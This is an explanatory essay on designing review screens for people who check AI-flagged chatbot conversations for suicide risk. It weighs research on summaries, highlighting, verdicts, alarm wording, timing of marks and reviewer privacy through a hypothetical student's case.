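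A summary can put the three remarks side by side, which makes the pattern much easier to see. But it also leaves out the ordinary messages, and almost anyone can look troubled in a selection of their gloomiest lines. Suppose one in 100 messages from a safe student sounds ominous out of context. Then about one in eight safe students who wrote 120 messages, as Daniel did, would have written at least three that sound ominous.

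According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), people overseeing an AI system must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. In Daniel's case, the flagged message alone doesn't give the reviewer that information, and the reviewer would probably miss it in the full transcript. The summary helps with both problems, but the reviewer could still misinterpret the information in it.

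### Risk that builds over days

Weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one student in 1,000 is in a suicidal crisis, and each of Daniel's remarks is five times as common among those students as among others. One remark raises the chance that he is in crisis from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the remarks are independent, all three raise it to about 11%. They would count for less if Daniel were just gloomy about everything.

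A system that reviews messages one at a time can lose evidence of a crisis that is spread across three messages, even if the classifier flags all three. Three reviewers might each see one message, days apart, and reasonably dismiss it.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that safety tests have the same weakness, because they often judge a chatbot by its last message. Newer tests tend to use about five turns, while harmful spirals often last hundreds of exchanges. The paper recommends recording when signs of risk first appear and how they develop. It also notes that disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people can occur without overtly unsafe text. A review screen could therefore show the time of each message, since a student who has started doing chemistry at four in the morning may not be sleeping.

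More context still wouldn't settle the question because, as the paper points out, two people can write similar things in very different states of mind.

OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, carry evidence from one conversation to another. A specially trained model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality.

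These summaries inform ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI doesn't say that human reviewers receive them. A reviewer would also need to know more than the average score. The factuality score of 4.34 could come from about two thirds of summaries scoring 4 and the rest 5, which might mean only small slips. It could also come from 78% scoring 5 and 22% scoring 2, in which case more than a fifth could be seriously misleading. The two scores also don't directly show how often a summary omits a warning sign.

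### Highlighted passages

Software can instead highlight worrying passages in the transcript and leave the rest visible. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which software marked suspicious areas on medical images. The marks helped people find the cancers that the software marked, but people missed more of the unmarked cancers than they did without the software. Similarly, if a classifier highlighted only Daniel's third remark, a reviewer might pay less attention to the other two.

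The best evidence about text comes from *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019). In its main experiment, 1,337 online workers made 14,085 judgements, such as whether a study involved older adults or whether a product review was about a book. The researchers varied how many documents had useful highlights.

Good highlights saved time but didn't significantly improve accuracy. In a follow-up with longer pages, highlights cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23 seconds to 13. Bad highlights could reduce accuracy. When only a third of the product reviews had useful highlights, people judged the reviews less accurately than people who saw no highlights.

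People sometimes worked faster when all the highlights were useless than when a third were useful. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that in the first case people learned to ignore them. A crisis classifier would sometimes be right, so its highlights may be harder to ignore.

The researchers also tested highlights from three computer programs, which were useful between 18% and 62% of the time, depending on the program and the task. One program, built to find the passage that answers a question, highlighted something even when the document contained no answer. A program instructed to find signs of suicide might likewise highlight part of an ordinary chemistry conversation, so it should be able to highlight nothing.

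In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), professional moderators judged social media posts about 1.3 seconds faster when structured tags explained what might be wrong with a post. Showing them a general policy didn't save time, and neither aid changed their accuracy. The moderators were already highly accurate, so the tags had little room to improve their accuracy.

Based on these results, highlighting is better for saving time than for catching more crises. Reviewers could catch more if they used the saved time to read more of each conversation, but a company might give them more flags to review instead.

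### Source lines or a verdict

Designers also have to decide whether the summary should state a conclusion. A label such as "Possible suicidal intent, high confidence" saves the reviewer some thought, while a list of Daniel's three remarks leaves the judgment to them.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared these approaches in a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. People judged whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. Separate groups, averaging 72 people, each used one of ten versions of the screen. One version gave no help, and the others showed different combinations of an AI fact-checker's search results, quotations from websites, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores.

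The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. People working without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw search results and selected quotations. No other version produced a significant improvement.

When the AI fact-checker's verdict was correct, showing people the quotations without the verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the verdict and the AI's reasoning raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was correct, but made people less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

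This is the closest evidence on summaries with source links, and it favours showing Daniel's words without a verdict. The software would have to copy his words exactly, as the fact-checker did with its quotations, because a paraphrase can introduce a conclusion. For example, "Daniel is giving away his possessions" is more alarming than his request for help with a message about a guitar.

The inference has limits, because inaccurate sentences were common in the experiment and crises are rare. When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of raters, who had by then had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced accuracy. A company should therefore repeat such tests with experienced reviewers, since an aid that helps new staff may make them less accurate a few months later.

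A screen could also show two readings of a conversation, such as "may be preparing for suicide" and "wants to finish an essay". In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's first choice was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper interprets this difference as a sign of over-reliance, but seeing the second answer doesn't seem to have lowered people's accuracy. The comparison used only 122 items, all ones on which the AI had low confidence, so it only weakly supports showing two readings.

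### Yes-or-no alarms and graded ones

A yes-or-no alarm looks the same for Daniel's third remark as for an explicit suicide plan. A graded alarm could score the plan 95 out of 100 and Daniel's remark 30, which gives the reviewer more information if the scores are accurate. But the low score may also lead the reviewer to dismiss Daniel at a glance.

Patterson and Kunar tested the wording of software alarms with 152 people, who each searched 300 mammograms for cancer. One in ten mammograms contained a cancer, and the software was right two thirds of the time. Some people saw definite messages ("Cancer Present"), and others saw hedged ones ("Cancer Likely"). The software either labeled only the images where it suspected cancer or labeled every image, marking the rest "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

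People missed the fewest cancers overall when the message was definite and appeared only on flagged images. The four versions didn't differ significantly in false alarms. People missed more cancers when every image had a message, perhaps because an explicit all-clear discouraged them from searching. This is a reason not to label the unflagged parts of a transcript "no concern".

The experiment is weaker evidence against graded alarms because "Likely" appeared on every suspicious image, whereas a real score would distinguish strong evidence from weak. Patterson and Kunar cite a 2017 paper by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe whose title says that graded marks "can be more effective than binary marks".

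The evidence from text is also mixed. Ramírez and colleagues tried highlighting in which words were darker if more people had independently marked them. In all three tasks, the combined judgements of people who saw the highlights were slightly better than those of people who didn't, although individuals weren't more accurate. But in the fact-checking study, showing a verdict with a confidence score made people do worse on sentences where the verdict was wrong. Showing the verdict alone had no statistically significant effect on those sentences.

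Marks can also unintentionally suggest a grade. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that, among 861 healthy women, readers were more likely to recall women with larger marks on their mammograms. Some of the marked areas may have looked more suspicious anyway, so mark size may not have caused the recalls. Still, a designer should be careful about highlighting a whole paragraph when only four words triggered the classifier.

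Telling reviewers how accurate the software is may not help them. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* compared people who knew the software's accuracy with people who didn't, and found that those who knew made worse decisions.

### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer could read the conversation and make a provisional decision before the software shows its score or highlights. Having first looked for danger without help, the reviewer should be less likely to accept a wrong flag or to assume a conversation is safe because the software didn't flag it.

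Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing the computer's marks before and after a person answers. Twenty students searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, and 10% of the images contained a cancer. In one condition, a red box marked any suspicious area from the start. In the other, the box appeared after the student had answered, and the student could then change the answer.

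Students missed 21% of cancers when the box appeared later and 29% when it was there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. The benefit came from images in which the box marked the wrong place. When the box was right, students missed more cancers if it appeared later (11%) than if it was there from the start (6%), perhaps because they didn't want to abandon their first answer. The best order therefore depends on how often the software is right, and a very accurate classifier might help more if reviewers saw its marks immediately.

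Showing the box later didn't significantly help students find cancers that the software had failed to mark. Daniel's first two remarks are also unmarked, so asking the reviewer for an early judgment would help him only if the reviewer had enough time and context to find them.

Some researchers worry that people search less carefully at first if they know software will check afterwards. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of an image before the software's marks appeared than when no marks were coming. The students in Kunar's experiment still did better overall when the box appeared later, but a reviewer with a growing queue might be more tempted to leave the searching to the software.

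In another experiment with 20 students, when students could choose to see the box after answering, they did so on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the box appeared automatically (32% versus 26%), but had a lower false alarm rate (17% versus 30%). Reviewers might likewise ignore a button labeled "show earlier warning signs", so a company that wants reviewers to see those signs should display them by default.

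### Reasons, ranking and feedback

Requiring a written reason could slow down a reviewer who is about to dismiss a flag without thinking. The record would also help an auditor tell a careful dismissal from a careless one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people's tendency to over-rely on automated advice appears to vary with how accountable they are, which gives some support to requiring reasons.

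Direct evidence is less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested exercises meant to make people think critically about an AI's plan for a writing task. Few of the differences in how often people overlooked the AI's errors were statistically significant. The exercises differed from writing a reason for a decision, so the result is only a rough guide.

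If each reason took 30 seconds to write, the hypothetical queue of 10,890 flags a day would need another 91 hours of work, a quarter more than the reading. Reviewers would probably start pasting stock phrases. Writing a reason also can't make up for missing information. Someone who saw only Daniel's third remark could think hard, write "discussing an essay deadline", and still be wrong.

Ranking flags by urgency speeds up the response to those at the top, but reviewers may also treat a flag's position as a cue to whether it is real. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring tenth of flags contained half the crises. About 41% of the flags in that tenth were real, compared with 4.6% of the rest. A rational reviewer who knew this would demand nearly twice as much evidence for a flag in the lower group as for one in an unsorted queue. Daniel's flag would probably be in the lower group. The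 software could sort the queue by urgency without showing reviewers the rank, although they might guess it from the conversations.

Urgency and severity also need separate scores. A detailed account of a suicide attempt five years ago may contain more alarming words than Daniel's wish to finish everything tonight, but Daniel's message is more urgent because he gives a time.

Feedback on outcomes could correct these habits, but a company often can't interpret the outcome. If Daniel is well a month later, the alert may have saved him, or he may never have been in danger. Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that immediate feedback could also make reviewers stricter. The screen might more usefully show reviewers, at the end of the week, how experienced clinicians judged the same conversations and why.

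### What oversight workers ask for

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops with 12 people who had graded university work. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers and then designed a screen for the job.

Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. They wanted a clearer description of their role, and ways to sort the answers so they could focus on the most important ones. Several groups asked for confidence scores and highlights showing what had influenced the AI. All four wanted more contact with other people or with the AI itself. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade because it encouraged them to regrade everything.

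Faas and colleagues recorded what people wanted but didn't test whether the designs helped them find more errors. The experiments give little support to some of the requests, since confidence scores didn't make people more accurate and highlights mostly saved time. The workshops are better evidence about what frustrates people, which matters in itself and could affect how long reviewers stay in the job.

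Other ideas wouldn't transfer to crisis review, such as one group's proposed "Board of Shame" for sharing funny student answers. Crisis reviewers also need to talk to colleagues about strange cases, but passing around a suicidal person's messages would be a serious betrayal.

Gaube and colleagues' framework recommends prioritised alerts, a recorded rationale for decisions and feedback on past outcomes. They apply its planning template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template exposed a gap in the plan, where two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. But they didn't measure whether any of the framework's recommendations helps people catch more errors.

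### More context, less privacy

Besides the homework and the three remarks, Daniel has asked about a rash, and on day 8 he wrote that his father becomes violent when drunk. A reviewer who reads the full transcript will learn all this, even if Daniel turns out to be safe.

Most people whose conversations reviewers read are safe. In the invented queue, 9,990 of the 10,890 daily flags are false alarms. If each came from a conversation as long as Daniel's, showing full transcripts would expose about 2.4 million messages a day from people who were not in crisis. Showing the flagged message with three on either side would expose about 70,000. People who know strangers may read everything might also stop confiding in the chatbot, and reviewers would then have fewer signs of crisis to find.

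Yet the reviewer may need to see the most private message. An alert to his father could put Daniel in danger, and a reviewer who has seen only the three remarks can't know that. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that overseeing people's conversations with AI in healthcare can create privacy problems, but their framework doesn't resolve them.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends that researchers who use transcripts adopt several protections, including strict access controls and keeping people's identities separate from their data. A review team could adopt some of these too, since a reviewer can judge the conversation without knowing Daniel's name and a colleague can contact his family without reading about his rash.

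The software could also reveal the conversation in stages, starting with the three remarks and the messages around them, which would be enough for a first judgment. If the remarks were ambiguous, the reviewer could open more of the transcript, and the company could log each request to discourage reading out of curiosity. The message about Daniel's father could stay hidden until the reviewer decided to send an alert, then appear automatically before anyone contacted Daniel's home.
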